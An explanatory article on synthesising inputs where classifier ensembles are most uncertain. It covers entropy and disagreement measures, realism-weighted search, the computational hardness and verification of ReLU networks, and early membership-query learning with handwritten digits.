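# Synthesising realistic inputs to find where a model is uncertain

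## What it means to look for a model's most uncertain input

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of several labels. For some inputs, those probabilities are nearly equal, or several classifiers trained on the same data give different answers. The training data does not determine the right label for these inputs. Researchers can look for them in a pool, which is a fixed collection of existing inputs, or use search to construct new ones, which is called input synthesis. Synthesis can find cases that no pool contains, but it also tends to produce inputs that would never occur in practice, so much of the research goes into keeping the results realistic.

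An old machine learning fable illustrates how such gaps in the data arise. An army wants a neural network that can spot tanks in a wood. Its researchers photograph the wood with tanks on a sunny day and without tanks on a cloudy day, and the network learns to sort the two sets perfectly. It then fails on new photographs because it had learned to detect sunshine instead of tanks.

This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects decades of retellings, shows that they contradict one another on almost every detail. It suggests that the story grew out of a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked from the audience whether a network might only be telling a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have shown that it was. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that a modern image network would fail in quite this way,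 which is that engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images.

The fable is therefore poor evidence about how often networks go wrong, but its logic holds. The army's photographs that contain a tank are exactly the ones taken in sunshine, so you cannot tell from them whether the labels refer to tanks or to sunshine. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use a version with Soviet tanks in the sun and American tanks under cloud in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the task of noticing such an ambiguity and asking a person about it "inductive ambiguity identification".

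One more photograph, of a tank under cloud, would settle the matter. If a person labels it "tank", that rules out the sunshine reading. But a naive search that can set every pixel freely, and looks only for an input on the border between the network's two answers, might propose random pixels of middling brightness. For a network that responds to brightness, that image sits right on the border. A person will correctly label it "no tank" and the network's brightness threshold will rise a little, but the label won't help distinguish tanks from sunshine. A useful search has to prefer the cloudy tank to the random pixels, and a measure of uncertainty alone may not do that.

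### Measuring the doubt

The usual measures work on an ensemble, a set of *M* models trained on the same data, often from different random starting points. Write $p_m(c \mid x)$ for the probability that member *m* gives to label *c* on input *x*, and $\bar p$ for the average over members. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, set out the two standard quantities. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the averaged prediction is:

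$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_c \bar p(c \mid x)\,\log_2 \bar p(c \mid x)$$

Ensemble disagreement, in its most common form, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual members:

$$I(x) = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

Both quantities are in bits if the logarithms are base 2, and neither can exceed 1 bit when there are two labels. Two members and two labels are enough to show how the quantities differ.

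| Member A: probability of "tank" | Member B: probability of "tank" | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When both members output 50/50, the picture itself is probably ambiguous, such as a dark shape at dusk that could be a tank or a boulder. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it remains however many photographs the researchers add. When each member is certain of a different label, the picture may be perfectly clear, but the training data don't determine which member is right. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a label from a person would remove it. For example, a tank under cloud produces this disagreement if one member has learned to detect tanks and the other has learned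 to detect sunshine. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so choosing inputs by entropy means labelling some pictures from which no model can learn anything, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out.

Measuring disagreement also has problems. When two members output 0.6 and 0.4, they favour different labels, but the mutual information is close to zero. Researchers also dispute what should count as maximal ignorance. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. If the coin is certain to have either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, it is a full bit. Many people would say the first case involves more ignorance, but mutual information is highest when confident members contradict each other.

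Wimmer and colleagues argue that shortcuts in the training data produce this kind of contradiction, and their experiment resembles the tank fable. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9), coloured the images according to class, and trained ensembles of three networks. Then they tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training data. When the colour cue was strong enough, disagreement was close to its maximum on most of the zeros, and each network was nearly certain of its answer. Ensembles trained without colour showed varying mixtures of doubt and disagreement on the same zeros. The high scores therefore came from an ambiguity in the data. But the zeros were equally unfamiliar to both kinds of ensemble, so the size of the score didn't indicate how unfamiliar the input was.

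In the last row of the table, both members answer "tank" with certainty, so they score zero on either measure, whether or not there is a tank. Members trained alike can pick up the same shortcut. In one variant of the digit experiment, where the cue was a single coloured pixel present in every training image, the members started to agree again as training went on. Large language models, programs that generate text, also share errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 of them to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give a third. The errors of more accurate models coincided more. Members of a single ensemble have far more in common than these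 models do, so there is little reason to expect them to share fewer errors, and their agreement should not count as proof that the answer is right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same limit on detecting errors, which is that an error models share consistently leaves no contradiction to find.

Disagreement between models has limits as a measure of uncertainty, even in principle. In a talk that became *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jessica Taylor drew four plus signs and four minus signs on a plane, then four boundaries that each separate them correctly. When the boundaries classify a new point differently, the system asks a person. The "Knows What It Knows" learning framework adds a formal guarantee to this idea. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has done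 well so far and answers only when they agree to within a tolerance ε. Otherwise it reports that the case is ambiguous and receives a label. For small finite sets of hypotheses, or simple linear ones, it can avoid serious errors with high probability while asking only a limited number of questions. The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, and Taylor objects that no one's list will include the real world. *Position* (2026) raises the same objection to the entropy formulas, which assume that the model family can represent the process behind the data. If every member of an ensemble detects brightness, for example, their disagreements will depend on where each sets its threshold, not on whether the image contains a tank.

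### Why nobody can list the candidates

Finding the most uncertain input by scoring every possible input is infeasible, even when the inputs are tiny. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A computer that had scored a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than one part in 10^209, and nearly all the images it scored would have looked like static.

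Sampling from the world avoids the static but can miss rare types of input. If a type has a natural frequency of one in a million, a sample of a million inputs will contain none about 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about three million. A system that handles a billion inputs will receive about a thousand of that type. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that chatbot behaviour too rare to show up in testing will still occur once the public uses a model at scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the same arithmetic, with the 99th percentile of risk across queries indicating what to expect in 100 queries and the 99.99th what to expect in 10,000. A test on 100 queries gives little information about the 99.99th percentile.

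A pool is still often enough. If it holds *N* inputs and the informative type has frequency *f*, it contains about *Nf* of them. When that number is comfortably above one, scoring the whole pool and taking the top few is simple and takes little compute. The results are also as realistic as the pool itself. A few million outdoor photographs will surely include some armoured vehicles in bad weather, so Taylor and colleagues describe picking the deciding image from a large unlabelled dataset as more realistic than the alternative of synthesising one. Searching the pool fails when *Nf* is well below one, or when whoever collected the pool repeated the original coincidence.

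A generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training images, can make a pool of any size, but larger pools take more computation. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) wanted synthetic training images that were hard for a classifier to label. They steered the generator towards images with high predictive entropy as it produced them, instead of following the standard approach of generating a huge set and discarding most of it. On ImageNet-1k, a benchmark with a thousand categories of photograph, their method beat earlier results with an eighth of the generated images, and steering used up to five times less computation than generating and discarding. Because they scored images by entropy, these results do not show that they found epistemic gaps in particular.

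### The general problem

Most methods of input synthesis are versions of one optimisation problem:

$$\max_{x \in A}\; U(x) + \lambda \log p(x)$$

Here *U* is the uncertainty score, *A* is the allowed set (the inputs the search may return), and *p(x)* is an estimate of how likely the input is to occur. The second term is the realism term, and its weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much uncertainty makes up for a given drop in probability. Suppose *U* is disagreement over two labels, so it is at most 1 bit, and logarithms are to base 2. With λ = 0.1, a full bit of disagreement makes up for a drop in probability by a factor of 2^10, about a thousand. With λ = 0.01, the factor is 2^100. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use this objective to construct sequences of behaviour for a person to judge. They report that at λ = 0 the results can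 be incomprehensible and unlikely ever to occur, while a large λ keeps the search from reaching anything interesting.

Whoever sets up the problem has to choose a score, a search method and a definition of "natural". The score can be entropy or disagreement. Reddy and colleagues use disagreement, measured as the average divergence of each ensemble member's prediction from the ensemble mean, which is another form of the mutual information.

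Most methods search by reversing ordinary training, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the input in small steps that raise the objective. This search can end at a local maximum, an input that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Some methods use sampling instead. The steered generator of Askari-Hemmat and colleagues in effect draws images from *p* after reweighting it towards high entropy, and the strength of the steering corresponds to 1/λ. *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) applies a related technique to medical scans.

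What the search returns depends mostly on how "natural" is defined. The grey pixel field and the cloudy tank may both score a full bit, the field because two brightness detectors have slightly different thresholds, and then only *p* separates them. An estimate of *p* fitted closely to the army's own photographs, which included no such tank picture, would be near zero for both images, and the search would miss the only useful one. An estimate fitted to photographs in general would keep the tank and drop the pixel field. *OFAL* (2025) replaces *p* with a penalty on distance from an existing input, so "natural" means close to that input. Each definition also determines what counts as out-of-distribution, because the term only has meaning relative to a reference distribution. The cloudy tank is out-of-distribution relative to the army's photographs but ordinary among photographs in general.

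People want the resulting inputs for two purposes. One is active learning, in which researchers ask a person to label an input and then retrain the model on the answer. The label must be able to change the model, and the person must be able to understand the input. In early experiments with constructed questions, human labellers could not make sense of what they saw.

The other purpose is testing a model before release. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that random testing could miss every catastrophic failure even with as many trials as the agent had received in training, while a guided search found failures with several orders of magnitude fewer trials. That search looked for failures directly, and looking for uncertainty is only a partial substitute because models also make mistakes with high confidence. Taylor's talk gives the example of a classifier that correctly labelled a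 photograph of a panda with 57% confidence, then called it a gibbon with 99% confidence after an alteration too small to matter to a person. A tester also needs to know how often a failure will occur, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure does not establish its probability. The realism term can steer a search towards inputs that are likely to occur, but the failure's frequency must be estimated separately.

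## Why the search can stop at the wrong input: two small networks worked by hand

Whether a search in small steps can get stuck at a local maximum depends largely on whether the problem is convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as a disc does and a ring does not. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, so the graph curves upwards like a bowl. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is a convex problem, and so is maximising a function shaped like an upside-down bowl over a convex set. In a convex problem, a point that no small step improves is the best point, but this is not guaranteed in a non-convex problem.

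### Linear models leave little to search for

A linear classifier with two labels gives one of them the probability σ(*w·x* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a number, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Predictive entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit exactly where *w·x* + *b* = 0. With two inputs that equation describes a line. With 784 pixels it describes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A formula gives the most uncertain input closest to any starting point $x_0$:

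$$x^* = x_0 - \frac{w\cdot x_0 + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −10 and a start at (4, 2), the fraction is 10/25 and the answer is (2.8, 0.4).

Disagreement between two linear models is almost as easy to maximise. The difference between their outputs is also linear, so if each coordinate can vary between fixed limits, the difference is largest at one corner of the allowed set and smallest at the opposite corner. We can find both corners from the signs of the difference's coefficients, and the disagreement is greatest at whichever corner has the larger absolute difference.

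The difficulty therefore comes from the network. A generator can also cause it, even when the classifier is linear. The most uncertain images still lie on a hyperplane, but the latent vectors that produce them can form a folded surface or several separate pieces.

### Two networks that agree on the data

A network with one input and one output is enough to show the problem. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute *r*(*z*) = max(0, *z*). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. A weighted sum of ReLUs can produce any zigzag, with one unit for each kink and a weight equal to the change in slope there.

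Let network A take the values 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, with straight lines between them and zero everywhere outside. Its slope runs through 0, 1, −1, 3, −3 and 0, which means changes of +1, −2, +4, −6 and +3:

$$A(x) = r(x) - 2r(x-1) + 4r(x-2) - 6r(x-3) + 3r(x-4)$$

At *x* = 3, for example, the terms add up to 3 − 4 + 4 = 3. Network B outputs zero everywhere. Both networks would perfectly fit a training set of three examples at *x* = 0, 2 and 4, all labelled 0. For networks that output a number, a common measure of disagreement is the variance of their outputs, which for two networks is ((A − B)/2)².

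| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Network B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

The networks disagree most at *x* = 3. Gradient ascent starts at *x* = 0.5 and moves each time by 0.4 times the slope of the score. Between 0 and 1 the score is *x*²/4 and its slope is *x*/2, so every step multiplies *x* by 1.2, giving 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.037. Past 1 the slope is negative, and the next step leads back to 0.844. The search then hovers around 1, or settles there if the steps shrink. The same happens from any start between 0 and 2, and the score at 1 is only one ninth of the best. A search that starts at exactly 2, at or below 0, or at or above 4 does not move, because the slope there is zero.

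The odds get worse with more inputs. Let A take *n* inputs and add up its zigzag over all of them, while B stays at zero. The search moves each coordinate to 1 or 3, depending on which side of 2 it started, so there are 2^*n* peaks with coordinates between 0 and 4. For *n* = 20 there are 1,048,576 peaks, and the highest is the one with every coordinate at 3. About one random start in a million reaches it. A typical start ends with ten coordinates at 1 and ten at 3, giving a variance of 400, while the maximum is 900. A thousand restarts have about a 72% chance of getting at least 17 coordinates right, for a variance of 729 or more. Their chance of reaching 900 is only about one in a thousand, even though 729 might look like good progress.

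This problem is still easy to solve, because each coordinate contributes separately to the sum. We can hold nineteen coordinates fixed, scan the remaining one from 0 to 4, keep its best value and move on to the next. Twenty short scans are enough to find the highest peak. A large number of peaks therefore shows that gradient ascent from random starts is a bad way to solve a problem, but not that the problem is hard.

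### The worst case

Complexity theory gives evidence that this kind of search is inherently hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that, given a ReLU network and linear limits on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether any permitted input produces a permitted output is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

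The proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − *r*(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails, and it needs only one ReLU. A final unit adds the values of all *m* clauses, and its output reaches *m* only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always find the highest output of a ReLU network quickly could therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

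Network inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause come out as 1 without making any variable true or false. Katz and colleagues add a unit to prevent this, but substitution shows that the unit, as printed, also allows 0.5. Within that range, the expression *x* − *r*(2*x* − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero restricts each variable to those two values. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses a unit of this shape. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) adds a missing limit on how many digits a solution may need, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a single layer is enough for hardness.

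The result also applies to disagreement, because running two ReLU networks side by side and subtracting their outputs in a final layer gives another ReLU network. The variance is at least *t* exactly when A − B is at least 2√*t* or at most −2√*t*. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves directly that deciding whether two ReLU networks differ by at least ε for some input in a given set is NP-complete.

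This result applies to the worst network anyone could construct, so a particular trained network may still be easy to search. For a single input like the one above, the problem is trivial. Between two neighbouring kinks, A − B is a straight line and its square is largest at one end, so evaluating the score at the five kinks is enough.

### Four ways to search

| Method | How it chooses what to try | What it guarantees |
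|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with restarts | Climbs the slope from many random starts | With suitable steps, each run settles where the slope offers no improvement; more restarts make a miss less likely, at an unknown rate |
| Evolutionary search | Randomly alters the best inputs so far and keeps improvements | Gets arbitrarily close to the best score eventually, if alterations can reach every part of the allowed set; no useful time limit |
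| Markov chain sampling | Proposes random moves, accepting uphill ones always and downhill ones sometimes | In the long run, visits inputs with known frequencies that favour high scores; no useful time limit |
| Exact branch-and-bound | Splits the allowed set and discards parts that cannot contain the best input | The best score, or an upper bound on it if stopped early; the time can grow exponentially |

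If a fraction *q* of starting points leads to the best peak, *k* restarts all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. Nobody knows *q* for a real network, but in the one-input example it is a half for starts between 0 and 4, so ten restarts all miss the best peak about once in a thousand attempts.

In *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil show a case where the loss gradient did not point towards a much larger error nearby. They measured uncertainty as the variance over repeated runs of one network with random units switched off, and used its gradient to look for images that the network would misclassify. Around one handwritten digit, chosen as an illustration, they mapped the network's loss (its error on the correct label) on two planes. Within the same small distance of the digit, the highest loss was 0.285 on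 a plane containing the loss gradient and 0.811 on a plane containing the uncertainty gradient.

Evolutionary search needs only scores, so it also works when a network's gradients are unavailable. Vision scientists have used it to search the latent space of an image generator. It can jump across a valley if its random changes are large enough. In the example, a change from *x* = 1 improves the score only if the new *x* is between 2.33 and 3.67. If changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one in 260 is an improvement. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about one in 10^40 is.

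Results from an annual contest for tools that prove properties of networks suggest how such methods cope with more inputs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on SobolBox, a tool that combines a swarm of candidate inputs, a relative of evolutionary search, with local refinement. SobolBox found 42 of 47 violations that other tools showed to exist on networks with five inputs, but only 203 of 662 on sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. A simple gradient search found 38 of the 47 and all 662. The tasks and time limits also differed, so the number of inputs may not fully explain these results, but a gradient, unlike random changes, supplies a direction for every input at once.

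Markov chain sampling has a setting called temperature, *T*. It accepts a move that lowers the score by *d* with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), and over a long run it visits each input in proportion to exp(score/*T*). At *T* = 0.1, the chain would eventually visit *x* = 3 about 500 million (e^20) times as often as *x* = 1. To get there in small steps, it must first cross *x* = 2, which over a long run it visits only about 8% as often as *x* = 1. At *T* = 0.01, the long-run share of visits to the better peak is higher still, but that 8% falls to about one part in 10^11, so in practice the chain stays where it began. Simulated annealing, which lowers the temperature gradually, is a compromise, but it is guaranteed to reach the top only if the cooling is far too slow for most uses.

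Branch-and-bound can rule inputs out without trying them. Suppose a search has already found the score of 2.25 at *x* = 3. For *x* between 0 and 2, *r*(*x*) is at most 2, the term −2*r*(*x* − 1) is at most 0, and the other terms vanish. A is therefore between −2 and 2, and the variance is at most 1. This bound is crude, since the true maximum there is 0.25, but it is below 2.25, so the method can discard the whole left half. Between 2 and 4, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 10 for A, which is too high to rule anything out, so the method splits the range at 3, where a ReLU switches on. On each part, A is a straight line whose highest value is 3, which completes the proof that no input scores above 2.25.

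### How large a network exact methods can handle

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2^*n* cases to check. Katz and colleagues reduced this number by splitting on a ReLU only when necessary. In 2017 they proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, while earlier exact tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. The time depended heavily on the size of the region they checked. For one input, proving that the network's advice stayed constant within a distance of 0.01 took 6 seconds, but within 0.1 it took about four hours. Checking properties that involved two copies of a network doubled the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues could do this only for small networks.

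Verification tools have improved considerably since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later the contest had 13 tools and 30 sets, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It answered all 186 questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes each, and all 18 about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows one query to refer to several networks, so the standard language for posing such questions can now express disagreement between networks directly.

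The 138 million figure is easy to misread, though, because those questions concern only small changes to one given photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. Most ReLUs cannot switch within so small a region. Searching for the most uncertain image anywhere is a far larger problem. The tools can fail to settle questions even about small regions. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 questions about changes of at most one brightness level in 255. On image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible, it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided with 1,000 seconds for each.

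The number of inputs also matters, which gives generators an advantage because they can have few. One set of 21 problems joined an image generator to a network that evaluates its pictures. The combined networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The best tools settled 20 of the problems, again with each input restricted to a narrow range.

### Adding realism to the example

So far *x* = 3 has been the right answer because only disagreement counted. Suppose now that natural inputs follow a normal distribution around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Up to a constant, the natural logarithm of the density is −2(*x* − 1)², which is 0 at *x* = 1 and −8 at *x* = 3. An input near 3 is thus about 3,000 times rarer than one near 1, although this ratio would change if one measured the input on a different scale, such as its logarithm. With a realism term of weight λ, the two peaks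 score:

$$x=1:\;\; 0.25 \qquad\qquad x=3:\;\; 2.25 - 8\lambda$$

Inputs 1 and 3 tie at λ = 0.25. Below that weight the best input is 3, and above it the best input is 1. A small change in λ near the tie can therefore make the best input jump between 3 and 1, skipping the values in between.

The realism term also gives the flat regions outside 0 to 4 a slope towards the natural inputs, so a search that starts there can now move. When λ exceeds 0.5625, the pull towards 1 is stronger than the climb towards 3, so the peak at 3 disappears and gradient ascent with small steps reaches 1 from any start. This makes the search easy, but only by ruling out the input on which the networks disagree most. When λ is between 0.25 and 0.5625, both peaks remain, and a search that starts near 3 stops there, even though it is now the wrong input.

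Starting from natural inputs, as many methods do, has a similar effect without a realism term (λ = 0). Only about 2.3% of draws from this distribution exceed 2, so about one start in 44 leads to the higher peak.

### What a failed search shows

Anyone can verify a successful search by running both networks on the input and seeing that they disagree. A failed search is harder to interpret. A thousand random restarts have at least a 95% chance of hitting any given peak that attracts at least 0.3% of the starting points, but finding nothing is only weak evidence against narrower peaks. In the twenty-input example, the best peak attracts less than 0.0001% of the starting points.

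Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested this by hiding inputs on purpose. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 chosen inputs while classifying everything nearby correctly, then attacked the networks with gradient searches of 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps each and a standard collection of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260. Each network took at most 75 numbers as input, far fewer than a photograph has pixels. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the hidden inputs lay, on average, less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly. Ordinary networks aren't trained to hide inputs, so these miss rates don't carry over to them, but the results show that a long and apparently thorough search can fail even when the input exists.

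Only a proof or a bound can exclude such an input, and a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The same hidden inputs exposed errors in three leading verification tools. Two of them shared a component that silently assumed a particular layout for one type of layer, and they declared some unsafe networks safe. In the 2026 contest, one tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the winner could settle only 123. No one has refuted those proofs, but Zhou and colleagues recall that another tool reported the same perfect result in 2023 and turned out to be wrong.

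An upper bound is useful even when it is too loose to show whether a search found the maximum. Suppose someone searches network A only from starting points between 0 and 2 and finds a highest variance of 0.25. Applying the crude arithmetic above to the whole range from 0 to 4, without splitting it, gives an upper bound of 36. They can then claim only that the maximum lies between 0.25 and 36.

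## Handwritten digits in the early 1990s: constructed questions that people could not answer

After a search finds an input on which models disagree, someone has to label it. In the early 1990s, researchers who constructed questions for people found that labelling can fail even when the search works as intended.

Their questions were membership queries, in which a learning program picks an input and an oracle labels it. The oracle can be a person, another program or an experiment. The name comes from treating a concept, such as "pictures of a 7", as the set of all inputs that fit it, so labelling an input means deciding whether it belongs to that set. Leslie Valiant touched on such queries in 1984, in the paper that introduced the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied them alongside five other types, including the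 equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and receives a counterexample if the rule is wrong.

Much of this early work dealt with formal languages, where every string either belongs to the language or doesn't, so the oracle can always answer. The learner can ask about any input, even one that has no chance of occurring, as Eisenberg (1992) notes in *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples*. In the general problem set out earlier, this means the allowed set is the whole input space and λ is zero.

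### Finding a hidden unit by bisection

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (1990), Baum and Lang used membership queries to train neural networks with one layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it divides the input space along a hyperplane. Even with two hidden units, finding weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above. Backpropagation, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights at once in small steps and can stop at a poor solution. With queries, a learner can instead find the hidden units one by one.

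The method starts with two training examples that have different labels. At least one hidden unit must respond differently to them, so its hyperplane crosses the line between them. The learner queries the label of the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Twenty answers locate the crossing to within a millionth of the original distance. The learner then moves a short distance from the crossing in various directions, searching for the hyperplane again each time. With *n* inputs, *n* suitable points on the hyperplane are enough to solve for the unit's weights.

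Suppose the target network has two inputs and one hidden unit, which switches on when 3*x* + 4*y* exceeds 10. The oracle labels (0, 0) negative and (4, 4) positive. The search then repeatedly queries the midpoint between the nearest negative and positive points. The oracle labels (2, 2) positive, (1, 1) negative and (1.5, 1.5) positive, and the midpoints approach a boundary point at about (1.43, 1.43). If a second search finds the boundary point (2, 1), solving $w_1x + w_2y = 1$ at both points gives weights of 0.3 and 0.4, which is the line 3*x* + 4*y* = 10 with both sides divided by 10.

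Baum had proved that networks with up to four hidden units can be learned in polynomial time using queries. In larger networks, several hyperplanes can pass between the same two examples, and the search may find some of them repeatedly and never find others. Baum and Lang therefore tested the method on randomly generated target networks. On networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, or 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, backpropagation ran for 150 hours and got stuck at solutions that fitted only 90% of the training data. Query learning reached 99% accuracy in 1.5 hours. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, it found at least 197 of the hyperplanes in each of five trials. The comparison favours query learning because backpropagation never received the extra labels.

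Baum and Lang also taught a network the parity of 200 bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. The target network had 200 parallel hyperplanes, one for each step in the count, and the search found only 46 of them. The resulting network was still right 99.7% of the time, because those 46 were near the middle of the range and the missing hyperplanes affected only inputs that hardly ever occurred in the test. A random string of 200 bits has between 77 and 123 ones about 99.9% of the time.

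### People as the oracle

In these experiments the oracle was a program that could label any point. Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) suggested that queries could be answered for most problems of interest, for example by a human expert. Lang and Baum tried this with handwritten digits and reported in 1992 that it had failed.

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, which people labelled very inconsistently. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) reports that many of the images contained no recognisable character, only artificial combinations of characters.

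The method almost inevitably produces such images, because the midpoint between two pictures is the average of their pixels, which looks like two faint digits printed on top of each other. The midpoint between two different strings of bits contains halves, and parity has no standard meaning for halves, so before they began, Baum and Lang used a network that computes parity as the definition for fractional inputs. They had no comparable definition of "7" that covers the average of a 5 and a 7.

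Bisection also moves each question closer to the boundary, where people are least sure of the label. The midpoint is a good question for reducing epistemic uncertainty, since half the possible positions of the boundary would give it one label and half the other. But the picture also becomes more ambiguous, so the learner gets less information from each answer. A majority vote helps only at some distance from the boundary. If 60% of people would call an image a 7, about 65 independent answers give a 95% chance that the majority will say so. If only 51% would, reaching the same chance takes nearly 7,000 answers. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, so more careful labellers would probably not have solved the problem.

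Small errors then grow when the learner solves for the weights, because the points it uses lie close together. Suppose two points on a boundary line are 0.1 apart, and inconsistent answers push them off the line by 0.05 each, in opposite directions. The line through the shifted points is 45 degrees from the original. The method also needs about 7,800 answers for a single hidden unit, if the image has 784 pixels and each point takes ten questions.

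Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, expected constructed text to be similarly unintelligible. One later remedy is to construct inputs by searching only among the outputs of an image generator.

### Gaining a bit without reducing the error

Constructed questions can be poor choices even when every answer is correct. Freund, Seung and colleagues demonstrate this with the high-low game in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* (1992). The oracle has a secret threshold chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The learner names a number, and the oracle says whether it is above or below the threshold. After a few answers, the threshold must lie in some interval of length *L*.

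To make predictions, the learner picks a threshold at random from that interval. It mislabels a new input only if the input falls between its own threshold and the true one. Two random points in an interval of length *L* are *L*/3 apart on average, so if new inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the error is *L*/3. Each question about the midpoint halves the error, so after *m* questions it is (2^−*m*)/3. With randomly chosen questions, the error falls only in proportion to 1/*m*.

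Now let there be two secret thresholds. Each input consists of a number and a coordinate, 1 or 2, that says which threshold applies, and both coordinates are equally common. If the remaining intervals have lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$, the error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L_1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L_2}{3} = \frac{L_1+L_2}{6}$$

Asking about the midpoint of either interval rules out half of the remaining possibilities. This provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

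| Questions | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Information gained | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1/3 |
| Ten about coordinate 1 | 1/1024 | 1 | 10 bits | just over 1/6 |
| Five about each coordinate | 1/32 | 1/32 | 10 bits | 1/96 |

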